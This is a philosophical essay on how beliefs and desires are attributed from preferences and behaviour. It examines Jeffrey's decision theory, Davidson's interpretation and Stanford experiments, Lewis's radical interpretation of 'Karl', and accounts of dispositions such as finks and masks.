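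Now let the two sentences be X and not-X. "X or not-X" is a tautology, and she has no reason to be pleased or sorry that it is true, so Jeffrey sets its desirability at 0. The axiom becomes

0 = P(X)des(X) + (1 − P(X))des(not-X),

which rearranges to

P(X) = des(not-X) / (des(not-X) − des(X)).

If X has a desirability of 2 and not-X has a desirability of −1, her credence in X is −1/(−1 − 2), or one third. The formula makes sense if desirability is how welcome a piece of news would be, because someone who already expects X to be false will not be very disappointed to learn that it is.

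Preferences alone are sometimes enough to show which of two things she thinks more likely. Suppose she would be equally glad to learn that her parcel is coming today and that the pharmacy is open, but would much rather learn that the parcel isn't coming than that the pharmacy is shut. Then she must think it more likely that the pharmacy is open than that the parcel is coming. If both pieces of good news are worth 2, while learning that the parcel isn't coming is worth −1 and that the pharmacy is shut is worth −4, her credence is one third that the parcel is coming and two thirds that the pharmacy is open.

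To use any of this, the interpreter has to know which sentences are negations of which. Davidson's method for finding out uses the Sheffer stroke, a connective written "|" that means "not both". Logicians can define "not", "and", "or" and "if" from it. For instance, *s*|*s* means that *s* and *s* are not both true, which amounts to "not *s*". Let *v* be any sentence of the form *t*|*u*. Then *v*|(*v*|*v*) means that *v* and its negation are not both true, which is a tautology.

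Suppose the interpreter has noticed a sign that joins pairs of sentences, and wants to know whether it is the stroke. By the axiom, a sentence and its negation can't both rank above a tautology, or both below it. So he checks whether *s* and *s*|*s* ever rank on the same side of *v*|(*v*|*v*). If they never do, whatever sentences he chooses, and the speaker isn't indifferent among all the sentences of the form *s*|*s*, Davidson argues that the sign must mean "not both". "Or" would fail this test. "*s* or *s*" is equivalent to *s*, and "*v* or (*v* or *v*)" to *v*, so *s* and "*s* or *s*" would rank on the same side of *v* unless the speaker were indifferent among all sentences.

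Once the interpreter has identified the connectives, he can in theory measure the speaker's credence and desirability for every sentence without yet knowing what any simple sentence means. He then compares her credences with what is happening around her. If her credence in "The coffee is ready" is regularly high when the coffee is ready and low when it isn't, he will try the hypothesis that her sentence is true if and only if the coffee is ready. For words further from observation, he relies on which sentences she treats as evidence for others.

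### Does the unified theory work?

Davidson's proposal is attractive because it derives both the content and the strength of a belief from the same preferences. But it requires the speaker to be indifferent between any two logically equivalent sentences, however long, and real speakers aren't. If a few of the woman's preferences break the pattern for the stroke, the friend can't tell whether the sign means something else or she has lost track of a long sentence. Davidson would tell him to choose the theory that makes most sense of her overall, but the test works only if her preferences fit the pattern perfectly, and Davidson doesn't say how to weigh one departure against another.

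A second difficulty is that Jeffrey's theory doesn't fix the numbers uniquely, as the case of the man who hopes for snow showed. Davidson welcomes this as the counterpart of the indeterminacy he finds in meaning. He thinks that indeterminacy is no more troublesome than being able to weigh things in grams or ounces. But here are two accounts of a man who would like his train to be on time and the station café to be open.

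| | First credence | First value | Second credence | Second value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on time, café open | 0.25 | 2 | 0.375 | 4/3 |
| Train on time, café shut | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Train late, café open | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Train late, café shut | 0.25 | −2 | 0.125 | −4 |

Both accounts give him the same preferences, provided that nothing else he can think of is as bad as −4 on the first scale. In the first account, his credence that the train is on time is 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 given that the café is open. In the second, it is 0.625 and falls to 0.6 given that the café is open. So we can't tell from his preferences whether he takes an open café as slight evidence that the train is late. Converting grams to ounces never changes which of two parcels is heavier, but switching between these accounts changes what counts as evidence for him, which is what Davidson wanted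 to learn from the credences.

Davidson can reply that charity favours the first account, because an open café has nothing to do with late trains. That seems right for this man, but it means that the interpreter's own views about evidence settle part of what the speaker believes, when the preferences were supposed to settle it. Davidson called his theory a conceptual exercise, and said that it was not meant to explain how people come to understand one another in real life. It shows that preferences among sentences constrain belief and meaning together much more tightly than one would expect, but not that they determine what any actual person believes.

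### The Stanford experiments

In the 1950s, before he wrote any of this, Davidson tried to measure belief and desire in actual people, working at Stanford with the philosopher Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel. Earlier experimenters had measured one by making an assumption about the other. Suppose a student is indifferent between $4 and a coin toss for $10. If she treats the coin as fair, $4 is worth half as much to her as $10. If she values money in proportion to the amount, her credence in winning is 0.4. Davidson (2001) recalls in *Essays on Actions and Events* that different experimenters had interpreted the same kind of wager in these two ways, and that Ramsey's method made both assumptions unnecessary.

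The team used Ramsey's method to measure what money was worth to each subject. Moscati reports in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* that they ran the experiment in spring 1954 with nineteen male students hired through the university's employment service. They concluded that they had measured the utility of money and that the results supported expected utility theory. Early in 1955 Davidson and Suppes tried again with seven music students and a set of classical records as prizes. Many of the choices were intransitive, meaning that a student would choose one record over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. Moscati thinks the students probably found the records too similar.

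By the time of "Hempel on Explaining Action" (1976), Davidson was less impressed even by the successes. He says the team had been happy with a reading of "prefers" that made the theory look roughly true over a very limited set of alternatives. He also describes a complicated experiment with the economist Jacob Marschak. They measured utility both by Ramsey's method and by how often a subject chose one option over another, assuming that stronger preferences lead to more lopsided choices. He calls the results "inscrutable". He worried most that the experiments themselves might be changing people's preferences as they went along.

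He tested this with Merrill Carlsmith. They had subjects choose between every pair of options in a small set, then repeat all the choices over a series of sessions. The options were complicated enough that subjects couldn't remember their earlier choices, and nobody was paid until the end, so they had no feedback to learn from. Davidson reports in "Psychology as Philosophy" (1974) that the intransitive choices gradually disappeared, and that after six sessions every subject was close to perfectly consistent. So merely making choices changed later choices, which a theory of a person's preferences at one moment couldn't predict.

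He also found, unexpectedly, that almost all the inconsistencies vanished when he pooled each person's choices from all the sessions and took the option she chose most often from each pair as the one she really preferred. He concluded that people's underlying values had apparently been consistent from the start, and that people had got better at acting on them. He couldn't construct a formal theory to explain this, and he gave up experimental psychology.

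If subjects had been guessing every time, their pooled choices would have been about as intransitive as the choices from a single session, so the pooled result is evidence against guessing. But it doesn't show that the values were there from the start. A subject with no settled ranking at first might have made one up during the first two sessions and stuck to it for the rest. Her pooled choices would look just as consistent, because the later sessions would outnumber the early ones. To distinguish these possibilities, one would have to pool the early sessions by themselves and see whether they already gave the same ranking. Davidson doesn't report doing so. His data are therefore compatible with something like Chater's view, on which people improvise their preferences, provided they then stick to them.

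### Rationality as a condition of interpretation

Lee (2010), in *Reclaiming Davidson’s Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology*, argues that these anomalies changed Davidson's view of what rationality is. In their 1957 book on the experiments, Davidson and Suppes treated rationality as a simplifying assumption, like the frictionless plane in physics. They admitted that it distorted the facts, and said that failed predictions would require them to revise the theory, their way of applying it, or both. They also saw that it is hard to test whether someone's preferences have a certain structure unless those preferences stay the same during the test, but they treated this as a practical problem.

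By 1974 Davidson had come to think that no experiment could show people to be thoroughly irrational. He compared the relation "prefers" with the relation "longer than". We can assign lengths to objects only if "longer than" is transitive, so if a measurement seems to show otherwise, we suspect the measurement. Likewise, he doubted that we could say clearly what would convince us that a man, at one time and without changing his mind, preferred *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. If we want to attribute beliefs and desires at all, we are committed to finding them largely consistent.

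Lee thinks the data didn't force Davidson to accept this. Choices that grow more consistent are some evidence that preferences are transitive in the long run, and Davidson could have kept transitivity as an idealisation that sometimes fails. His comparison with length also falls short, because it shows only that preferences must be transitive to be put on a numerical scale, and someone can have preferences that don't fit on one. The music students' preferences among records were circular, but it would be strange to conclude that they didn't want any record more than any other.

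Suppes rejected another part of the argument, the claim that we can learn little from people's choices until we have interpreted their speech. Davidson's example is a man who takes an apple when someone offers him an apple and a pear. He may have been choosing the apple, or the red one, or the one on the left. Suppes (1985), in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, replies that this is an ordinary problem of experimental design. A physicist who wants to know which force is moving a particle also has to eliminate other causes, and a psychologist can swap the fruits round or use a green apple. Psychologists study animals' preferences this way, without relying on speech. Suppes also thinks that a dog waiting at the door may believe that its owner is about to arrive. Davidson denied this because he held that only creatures with language have beliefs.

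Suppes seems to be right about the fruit. An experimenter can even find out whether the man wants the best apple or the largest by offering him a large bad one. But it is hard to see how the man's choices of fruit could reveal that he believes Fermat's last theorem, which is one of Davidson's examples. Suppes allows that a theory of interpretation may be necessary for an important class of decisions, but he objects when Davidson extends the point to all decisions.

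### Does charity hide irrationality?

If an interpreter has to find people largely rational, he may explain away evidence that they aren't. Davidson says that we must "warp the evidence to fit this frame". He discusses an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which nearly everyone preferred $400 for certain to an even chance of $1,000, but preferred a one-in-ten chance of $1,000 to a one-in-five chance of $400. If *u* is the utility of the money and winning nothing is worth 0, the first choice implies that *u*(400) is more than half of *u*(1,000), and the second implies that it is less. Tversky pointed out that one can keep the theory by redescribing the outcomes. Getting nothing is worse for someone who has turned down a certain $400 than for someone who was never offered it, so perhaps winning nothing is a different outcome in each case. He added that, without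 some limit on redescription, one can always make the choices fit the theory.

Lee finds the same danger in the Stanford team's definition of indifference. The team counted a subject as indifferent between two gambles if she sometimes chose one and sometimes the other. Someone who switched because the experimenter described the same gambles differently would also count as indifferent. Because Kahneman and Tversky assumed that people believed the probabilities stated in the question, they did not need that definition. They could record such switches as reversals of preference, which is how they discovered framing effects.

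In the 1980s Davidson made more room for irrationality by dividing the mind into partly independent structures of belief and desire. A person can then believe something in one part of her mind and its opposite in another, as long as each part is reasonably consistent and she never combines the two beliefs. Lee notes that Davidson didn't apply this to reversals of preference. It would be a strained explanation of the woman who prices the rain ticket at $60 on white paper and $45 on blue, since she would need a separate part of her mind for each colour.

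A charitable interpreter can still detect her irrationality if he tests the excuses he makes for her. One excuse is that she likes white paper, in which case she should be willing to pay up to $15 to have a blue ticket reprinted on white. Another is that she is indifferent between buying and selling at any price from $45 to $60, in which case a small bonus for buying at $50 should persuade her to buy, whatever the colour of the paper. If she won't pay for the reprinting and still sells when the ticket is blue, despite the bonus, both excuses fail, and he should conclude that the colour is affecting her answers for no good reason. Davidson can accept this, because charity requires only that she be rational for the most part. He doesn't say how many such lapses a person can have before an interpreter should stop attributing beliefs to her.

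## How does Lewis's account choose a person's beliefs?

Davidson's interpreter starts from a mental attitude, such as holding a sentence true or preferring one sentence to be true rather than another. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, instead imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including how each part of him moves, what light and sound reach him, his physical history, and how he would have moved if things had gone differently. The task is to work out from these facts what Karl believes and desires, in our words and in his, and what his sentences mean.

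Lewis uses the all-knowing interpreter to ask how physical facts determine mental ones. He isn't proposing a practical way to find out what people think, and nobody will ever know as much about Karl as this interpreter does. He assumes that physical facts do determine mental ones, as far as anything does, so two physically identical Karls could not have different beliefs.

Lewis's interpreter uses common sense to work out what a person believes. Lewis holds that everyone already has a theory of persons, which consists of platitudes about how beliefs, desires and meanings relate to one another, to what people perceive and to what they do. This theory defines its own terms, so a system of states counts as a person's beliefs and desires only if it more or less conforms to the platitudes. Lewis keeps scientific discoveries out of the theory because adding them would change the subject. On this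 view, a psychologist might discover that some people have no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but she couldn't discover that belief is something other than what the theory says it is.

### The six principles and their order

Two of Lewis's six principles deal with Karl's beliefs and desires without mentioning his language. The Principle of Charity, like Davidson's, has the interpreter represent Karl as mostly right by her own standards, with allowance for understandable mistakes. It covers his desires as well as his beliefs. Lewis suggests a more exact version, in which a single inductive method, or way of getting from evidence to beliefs, would lead roughly to our beliefs from our evidence and to Karl's beliefs from his. A single set of basic values would also lead roughly to our desires given our beliefs, and to Karl's desires given his. The word "roughly" allows for the effects of upbringing,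 which may have taught Karl to beware of hasty generalisation or to like raw eel.

The Rationalization Principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, it should be good, by his lights, for it to go up then. Lewis states this in terms of decision theory. Karl's behaviour at a given moment should have an expected utility at least as high as that of any other way he could behave then. By "behaviour" Lewis means bodily movement, which includes Karl's fingers moving along a certain path but not his signing a cheque, because that description already mentions what he intends.

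The other four principles concern Karl's language, which in Lewis's examples looks like pig Latin:

- Truthfulness: if "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl should want not to say it unless there is a lion, should believe there is one when he hears it, and should expect the people he talks to to do likewise.
- Generativity: a finite and preferably simple set of rules should give the meanings of all his sentences.
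- Manifestation: unless he has some reason for secrecy, the sentences he could be brought to utter should mostly express things he strongly believes.
- Triangle: his beliefs and desires should be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis prefers that the interpreter first fill in all of Karl's beliefs and desires, in her own words, using only Rationalization and Charity. At this stage she treats his speech like any other movement she has to explain. She then uses those attitudes, with Truthfulness and Generativity, to work out what his sentences mean, and uses the Triangle Principle to work out how he would express his beliefs himself. She can ignore Manifestation, which follows from the other principles. If she can't take these steps separately, she can try every complete interpretation and keep those that best satisfy all six principles.

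Lewis's method is nearly the reverse of the one he found in Davidson's early papers. There the interpreter starts with the beliefs Karl would express in his own language and works out the meanings from them. Lewis objects that this puts too much weight on what Karl says and ignores the rest of what he does. Two interpretations might fit every sentence Karl holds true, even though only one explains where he walks and what he eats. Davidson's later theory also uses preferences, but only preferences among sentences. Lewis's first step doesn't require language, so an interpreter could use it to attribute to Suppes's dog the belief that its owner is about to arrive.

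### Why did Karl refuse the bet?

Suppose the friend offers Karl the same bet he offered the woman, a dollar at even odds on rain tomorrow, and Karl refuses. Here are two explanations.

| | Credence in rain | Cost to him of gambling at all | Expected value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karl doubts that it will rain | 0.3 | none | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 |
| Karl disapproves of gambling | 0.8 | as bad as losing $1 | 0.8 − 0.2 − 1 = −0.4 |

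Refusing is worth nothing to him either way, so both explanations make the refusal reasonable by the same margin. Stalnaker (2004) argues more generally in *Lewis on Intentionality* that an interpreter can rationalise an agent's behaviour with almost any beliefs if she is free to adjust the agent's desires.

Charity limits that freedom. Suppose it rains on two days in five where Karl lives. The local forecaster predicts rain before 90% of wet days and 15% of dry ones, and last night Karl heard him predict rain. Someone who started with a credence of 0.4 and took the forecast into account would now have a credence of

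(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.15) = 0.36/0.45 = 0.8.

To end up at 0.3 after the same forecast, Karl must have started at one in fifteen. He has lived all his life in a wet town and has no reason to start that low, so the interpreter should prefer the explanation on which he disapproves of gambling. If his physical history also includes parents who forbade card games, the disapproval makes sense too. If the forecast was for sunshine and Karl plays poker every Friday, she should prefer the explanation on which his credence is 0.3.

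### Karl as one of a kind

Lewis later decided he had asked the wrong question. In a postscript to the essay, Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, calls it "unduly individualistic" because it treats Karl as if he were the only creature of his kind. He compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. When a 58C is in a certain hardware state, it has the number 6099241494 in register 17. If one 58C were defective, so that this state didn't have its normal effects, someone who studied only that machine would have no reason to connect the state with the number. But Lewis says the machine does have the number in register 17, because that is what the state amounts to in 58Cs generally.

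Lewis treats people in the same way. The interpreter should choose a scheme for assigning beliefs and desires to physical states. The best scheme is the one that most fully satisfies the principles across Karl's whole kind, including what its members might have done as well as what they do. Karl then believes whatever the scheme assigns to the state he is in. He may believe that he is a fool even if the best interpretation of him alone would not include that belief.

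A state can fail to play its typical role in Karl, but Lewis insists that such failures can't be too common, since a state's typical role is what it does in most cases. He also admits that it may be unclear which kind Karl belongs to. If a broader and a narrower kind give different results, or if two schemes tie, then to that extent there is no fact about what Karl believes. Lewis also concedes that human beings may differ so much in their "hardware" that Karl's kind contains only Karl and the ways he might have been. In that case, the change from the 1974 version would make little difference.

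Elliott says in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis's 1974 essay has misled many readers about his theory. On Elliott's reading, the theory treats beliefs and desires as inner states with typical causes and effects. The propositions we use to describe those states are like the numbers on a temperature scale, which help us track how hot things are but aren't part of the heat. Elliott says that for Davidson, having a belief just is being interpretable as having it by the right principles. For Lewis, the principles summarise common-sense beliefs about the states. An interpreter uses them to find out which physical state plays which role, and a state would play its role even if nobody interpreted it. Lewis calls himself a realist about the mind in *Reduction of Mind* (1994), and Elliott quotes a passage from that paper in which Lewis classes any analysis that replaces inner causes with patterns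 of disposition as behaviourist.

This limits the force of step 2 of the instability argument, which requires a response to stay the same when irrelevant cues change. Suppose the woman who prices the rain ticket at $60 on white paper and $45 on blue is in a brain state that leads most people to price it at about $60 on any paper, pack an umbrella, and say that it will probably rain. Lewis can grant that she has no steady disposition to pay $60 and still say that her credence in rain is 0.6. She is like the defective calculator. She would lack the belief only if her state had erratic effects in people generally.

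Experiments might show that it does. If most people paid $15 less on blue paper, the drop would belong to the state's typical role, and Lewis could not treat the woman as an exception. An interpreter might then say that people take blue paper as a sign of dry weather, so that their credence in rain is 0.6 on seeing white paper and 0.45 on seeing blue. Lewis would object that people with ordinary lives have no reason to treat the colour of paper as evidence about the weather. If people went on packing umbrellas as before, the paper would seem to affect only what they will pay. But if what people paid, packed and said all varied independently, there might be no state that fills the role of a credence in rain closely enough to count as one.

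### Can choices single out one interpretation?

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that decision theory can't do the work that Lewis and Davidson need from it. On their reading, the interpreter learns Karl's preferences from his behaviour and then uses a representation theorem to deduce his credences and desires. They examine the available theorems and find at least one of three faults in each:

- Several conflicting sets of credences fit the same preferences, as happens with Jeffrey's theory.
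- The theorem demands so much of a person's preferences that no actual person comes close, as happens with Savage's.
- The theorem uses information that the interpreter couldn't get from the physical facts.

Richard Bradley's extension of Jeffrey's theory has the last fault. It gives a unique answer if Karl has preferences about conditionals, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer". An interpreter can watch Karl choose between a dinner of chicken with white wine and one of beef with beer, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no choice she could offer him would show which conditional he would rather have true.

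They think the leftover uncertainty is too great to be explained by vagueness in Karl's mind. He may well be more confident that he will have a successful career and it will snow in Copenhagen this December than that he will have a successful career and it will snow in London, even if his preferences don't settle this.

Elliott replies that Lewis never said that preferences determine beliefs. He attributes that idea to mid-twentieth-century behaviourists and doesn't find it in common sense. He also doubts that one can read Karl's preferences off his choices. In one example, Karl is cycling towards another cyclist who is in the wrong lane. He would most like to change lanes, then to carry on and let the other go round him, and least of all to stop. To learn how he ranks carrying on against stopping, an experimenter might take away the option of changing lanes. But if Karl discovers that he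 can't change lanes, he may suspect that the other cyclist can't either, and so stop. His choice would suggest that he had preferred stopping all along, but the experiment has changed his beliefs.

On Elliott's reading, the interpreter should consider how Karl would act after every course of experience he might have. A set of credences and values fits his present state only if, whatever he learned next, he would do what has the highest expected utility given those values and those credences updated on what he learned. This gives the interpreter more information than Karl's present choices do, but still not enough. We can see this by adding a forecaster to the example of the man who hopes for snow. The forecaster predicts snow before three quarters of snowy days and a quarter of other days.

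| Credence in snow before a forecast | Credence after a forecast of snow | Value of snow | Value of no snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 3 | −2 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 2 | −3 |

Both rows describe a man who trusts the forecaster to the same degree and updates correctly. They also predict the same choices before and after the forecast. An option with desirability *d* on the first row has desirability *d*/(1 + *d*/6) on the second, which rises whenever *d* does. So the two rows rank his options in the same order whatever he learns, as long as every prospect is above −6 on the first row's scale. His actual and possible choices therefore don't show whether he started at 0.4 or 0.6.

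Lewis expected this kind of result. Elliott quotes him as saying that the principles connecting states with behaviour and evidence leave content very badly underdetermined, and that we need further principles about what it is reasonable to believe and want to choose among the remaining interpretations. For example, if it has snowed on two in five such days in the man's life, a starting credence of 0.4 is the more reasonable one.

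Hattiangadi and Stefánsson anticipate an appeal to charity. They object that to say what Karl should believe on his evidence, the interpreter must already know facts about his mind, namely what his evidence is and what he believed before he got it. Elliott answers that the interpreter doesn't need to know these facts first. A state that round things typically cause is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round, but only if it also leads to the beliefs and actions one would expect of someone who has seen something round. The interpreter knows what physically affects Karl and how he moves, and from these she works out his experiences, beliefs, desires and options together, as one solves simultaneous equations. This seems to be a good answer to the charge of circularity, although nobody has written the equations down.

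Lewis also wanted the interpreter to favour natural contents over gerrymandered ones. She shouldn't, for example, attribute to Karl a desire to live for an even number of weeks if he was born on a Monday and to live a long time otherwise. Stalnaker doubts that this rule can help much when the interpreter has only behaviour to explain and no sentences whose predicates she could assign to natural properties. Even if it can, it doesn't help with the man who hopes for snow, since both accounts of him concern the same snow.

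### What if the evidence permits two opinions?

In *Representation and Rationality*, Buchanan and Dogramaci take Lewis to hold that Karl has whatever beliefs and desires would make him as rational as possible, given his evidence and his dispositions to act. On this reading, the interpreter can choose between starting credences of 0.4 and 0.6 only if one is more reasonable than the other. They argue that Lewis's account faces a problem whether or not evidence always favours a single opinion.

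Suppose the same evidence can permit more than one rational opinion, as many philosophers find plausible. Karl has found a couple of green emeralds in a quarry. A bold Karl concludes that the next one will be green, while a cautious Karl suspends judgement, and neither is irrational. They might still act alike. The bold Karl goes looking for the next emerald because he loves green stones. The cautious Karl goes looking partly because he also loves blue stones and thinks this one might be blue. Since their evidence and actions are the same, nothing else in Lewis's account could make their beliefs different.

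Suppose that evidence never permits more than one opinion. The interpreter must give Karl that opinion, and she can then give him whatever desires would make his actions perfectly sensible. So Karl counts as perfectly rational whatever he does, which is absurd. She could avoid this if many desires were unreasonable in themselves. Lewis thought a bare craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible, but Buchanan and Dogramaci doubt there are enough such desires to make a difference.

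Elliott's reply to the charge of perfect rationality is convincing. Lewis thought that common sense credits people with "a modicum of rationality" and expects them to make mistakes, and he didn't think that the best interpretation makes a person as rational as possible. Suppose Karl hears the forecast of rain, goes out without his umbrella and comes home soaked and swearing. An interpreter using ordinary standards would say that he forgot the umbrella, whereas one trying to make him as rational as possible might look for some desire that getting wet would satisfy.

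The case of the two Karls is harder for Lewis, though it isn't as strong as Buchanan and Dogramaci suggest. They say that the two could have all the same desires and dispositions to act. Suppose the bold Karl's credence that an emerald is green is 0.9 and the cautious Karl's is 0.6. Each is offered a bowl of soup and must choose whether to win it if the emerald is green or if a coin lands heads, knowing that the coin has a 75% chance of heads. If they like soup equally and choose sensibly, the bold Karl will bet on the emerald and the cautious Karl on the coin. Buchanan and Dogramaci allow an interpreter to consider how Karl would respond to new experiences, and hearing this offer is one. The two Karls could act alike in every such case only if their desires also differed, adjusted to their credences as in the two accounts of snow.

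Such cases are possible, and Elliott's defence doesn't remove them. If 0.4 and 0.6 are both reasonable places to start, Lewis has to say either that there is no fact about which credence the man had or that common sense contains a further principle that settles it. He had already chosen the second answer in 1974, when he wrote that if anyone proved that two different interpretations could perfectly satisfy every known constraint, this would only show that we hadn't found all the constraints. This is a statement of faith, and he called it a credo. Elliott grants that Lewis only sketched the principles needed to settle such cases. How much this matters depends on how far apart the remaining interpretations are. Hardly anyone has a credence in snow so exact that it must be 0.40 rather than 0.41, and Lewis loses little by leaving that open. The problem is more serious if the interpretations disagree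 about whether the man thinks snow is more likely than not, since the man could probably tell us.

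## How stable must a disposition be to be real?

According to step 2 of the instability argument, someone has a disposition to respond in a certain way only if her response stays the same when irrelevant cues change. By this standard, the woman who prices the rain ticket at $60 on white paper and $45 on blue has no disposition to pay $60. Whether this standard is right depends on what it takes to have a disposition, which philosophers have mostly studied through examples involving glasses, wires and poisons.

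### Finks and masks

On the simplest account, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if someone struck it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists Ryle, Nelson Goodman and Quine among the philosophers who accepted this account. C. B. Martin refuted it with an imaginary device called an electro-fink, which makes a live wire go dead as soon as a conductor touches it. The untouched wire is live, yet it would not carry a current if a conductor touched it. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, points out that a fast circuit-breaker does much the same, cutting off a current before it has had time to kill someone.

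A fink is something that removes a disposition when it is tested. Handfield's *Unfinkable dispositions* gives a more everyday case, in which someone stands ready to douse a flammable object before it can catch fire. A question can remove a belief in the same way. Suppose a man believes that his keys are at the office, but whenever anyone asks where they are, he pats his pocket before answering and finds them. He has the belief until somebody asks, but he would never report it.

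Finks also work in reverse. A device could make a dead wire live whenever something touched it, so the wire would conduct if touched even though it isn't live. Similarly, many people would say "102" if asked for 17 × 6, but it would be odd to say they had believed all along that 17 × 6 = 102, because they work it out when someone asks. An experimenter who gets a firm and honest answer therefore can't assume the person already had that opinion.

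A mask blocks the display of a disposition without removing it. Mark Johnston's example is a fragile glass in protective packing, which wouldn't break if struck. Alexander Bird, who calls masks antidotes, gives the example of a poison, which is still poisonous when the person who swallows it has also taken the antidote. A psychological example is an employee who thinks her manager's plan will fail but nods along in the meeting to keep her job.

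Lewis repaired the simple account by tying dispositions to intrinsic properties. Roughly, a glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property, such as its molecular structure, that would combine with a blow to break it if the glass kept that property long enough. He imagines a sorcerer who is fond of one glass and will cast a protective spell if anyone strikes it. The glass is otherwise exactly like the others from its production line, which are fragile, so Lewis concludes that it is fragile too.

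The same reasoning applies to the woman. On the simple account, she is disposed to pay $60 if her friend keeps only white paper in his desk, and she loses that disposition when he buys blue paper, even if she never hears about it. This can't be right, because nothing about her has changed. Her disposition doesn't depend on her friend's stationery, and an accurate description of it has to mention both colours.

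### Beliefs show in many ways

Ryle thought that a belief shows itself in many ways, unlike fragility, which shows itself mostly in breaking. *Ryle and Behaviorism* (2012), a blog post, quotes his complaint that philosophers often expect dispositions to have "uniform exercises". In Ryle's example, which Schwitzgebel discusses, someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin tells people so without hesitation and objects when others deny it. She also skates warily, shudders, imagines disasters and warns other skaters.

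Philosophers call a disposition multi-track if it shows itself in several ways under several conditions. *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, by Dennett, compares such a disposition to a bank balance. The bank is disposed to honour a customer's payments up to a certain amount, to charge her at a certain rate, and to release cash from its machines when she asks. The balance on her statement sums up this huge set of conditionals.

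Schwitzgebel's stereotypes include behavioural dispositions, phenomenal ones, such as a tendency to feel surprise, and cognitive ones, such as a tendency to form new desires that fit the belief. He suggests that phenomenal dispositions are harder to block. A gunman can stop Joe, who believes there is beer in his fridge, from mentioning the beer, but it is much harder to imagine Joe fully believing it is there and feeling no surprise when he finds the fridge empty. Putnam imagined "super-spartans" who feel pain but show almost none of the usual signs, which is a problem for anyone who defines pain by behaviour. People who hid their beliefs in this way would be no more of a problem for Schwitzgebel than the silent Muscovite.

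Moore and Botterill (2023), who defend representationalism, think in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that most beliefs have no stereotype at all. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 a.m. may pull up the duvet if she wants more sleep, or get out of bed quickly if she has a train to catch. She will act differently again at an airport or on a battlefield, and there are endless other cases. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena, by contrast, hardly connects with anything most people want, so its stereotype contains little beyond saying so when asked. Moore and Botterill conclude that examples like beer in the fridge seem to work only because most of us share the same customs and tastes.

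The length of the list is not a serious problem, since Dennett's bank balance also covers an endless list. It is harder to say what unites the items on the list. For the bank account, a sum of money unites them, and anyone who knows that the balance is $500 can work out which payments will go through. For the belief about the time, the content of the belief seems to unite them, since pulling up the duvet and leaping out of bed are both sensible at 6.30, depending on what the person wants. A dispositionalist can say this, but she then needs some of what Davidson and Lewis put into interpretation, because a list of typical responses doesn't explain what unites them.

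### Does "other things being equal" make the claim empty?

Schwitzgebel's dispositions hold only when other things are equal. Most accounts of fragility that allow for packing add the same qualification, so that a glass can count as fragile even if its packing would keep it from breaking when struck. Critics suspect that the qualification makes such claims empty. If it excludes every case in which a struck glass fails to break, then any glass would count as fragile, however hard it is to break.

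Schwitzgebel accepts that we have no rule for deciding in advance which exceptions to allow. He compares this to the claim that Los Angeles traffic slows at around five o'clock on weekdays, though perhaps not on a public holiday or after a freak snowstorm. Nobody could list all the exceptions, but the claim still has content, because fast traffic at five on an ordinary Tuesday would count against it.

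A claim about belief also has content, unless we keep defending it with excuses that we can't test. Suppose we say that Joe believes he has beer, but tells a thirsty guest he has none because he is stingy. If that excuse is right, he should admit to having beer when his guest doesn't drink alcohol.

Blue paper passes this test, but so does white paper, so the test does not show whether the woman's real price is $60 or $45. If we call blue paper an obstacle to her disposition to pay $60, we can remove it and her price goes back up to $60. But we could equally call white paper an obstacle to her disposition to pay $45, since her price falls to $45 when we remove it.

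Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, give another reason for not treating the paper as a mask. They ask what makes it true that someone is following a rule, such as the rule for addition, when she sometimes breaks it. One answer is that she is disposed to follow the rule but her other dispositions get in the way. Handfield and Bird reply that some of these are intrinsic to her and fairly permanent, so we can't treat them as mere interference. Likewise, if the woman's sensitivity to blue paper is a lasting feature of her, it belongs in the description of what she is disposed to do. Lewis, among others, would disagree, since he allows that a glass can be disposed both to break and not to break when struck, if one of its own properties would remove its fragility in time. But in his case we can clearly distinguish the property that would cause the breaking from the one that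 would prevent it, and we have no similar way to tell which colour of paper is interfering.

### Four reasons why a response may vary

Suppose that every morning for a week the forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, and the woman accepts the forecast. She minds getting wet enough for the umbrella to be worth carrying at that credence, and she packs it every day except Thursday. The lapse could have at least four explanations:

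- **Random error.** The phone rang as she was leaving, and she forgot.
- **A change of mind.** She heard a later forecast of sunshine.
- **A block on display.** Her brother had borrowed the umbrella.
- **An irrelevant cue.** She had written her shopping list on blue paper, and whenever she does that she leaves the umbrella at home.

A person can tend to pack her umbrella and still forget it now and then, and further observations will reveal the tendency. Random errors in her ticket prices would also average out. If the prices vary randomly around $60 with a standard deviation of $6, the average of 36 of them has a standard error of 6/√36 = $1, so it will usually be within $2 of $60.

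If she heard a later forecast, she had the disposition on Wednesday and lost it on Thursday. The disposition was still real on Wednesday, just as a new glass joint is fragile before annealing makes it less so. If her brother had the umbrella, she kept the disposition and may have looked for the umbrella.

In each of these cases, she would pack the umbrella on a morning when she expects rain and nothing goes wrong. With the shopping list, nothing went wrong on either kind of morning, but what she would do still depends on the paper. So only the irrelevant cue gives us reason to doubt that the disposition is real.

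A charitable interpreter could answer that white-paper mornings are the normal ones, because packing the umbrella is sensible for someone who accepts the forecast. This answer works well when we know that she accepts a forecast. It is less helpful with the ticket if she has seen no forecast, since a price of $45 may be as reasonable as $60. Lewis could appeal to what her inner state typically does in other people, but only if other people are steadier than she is.

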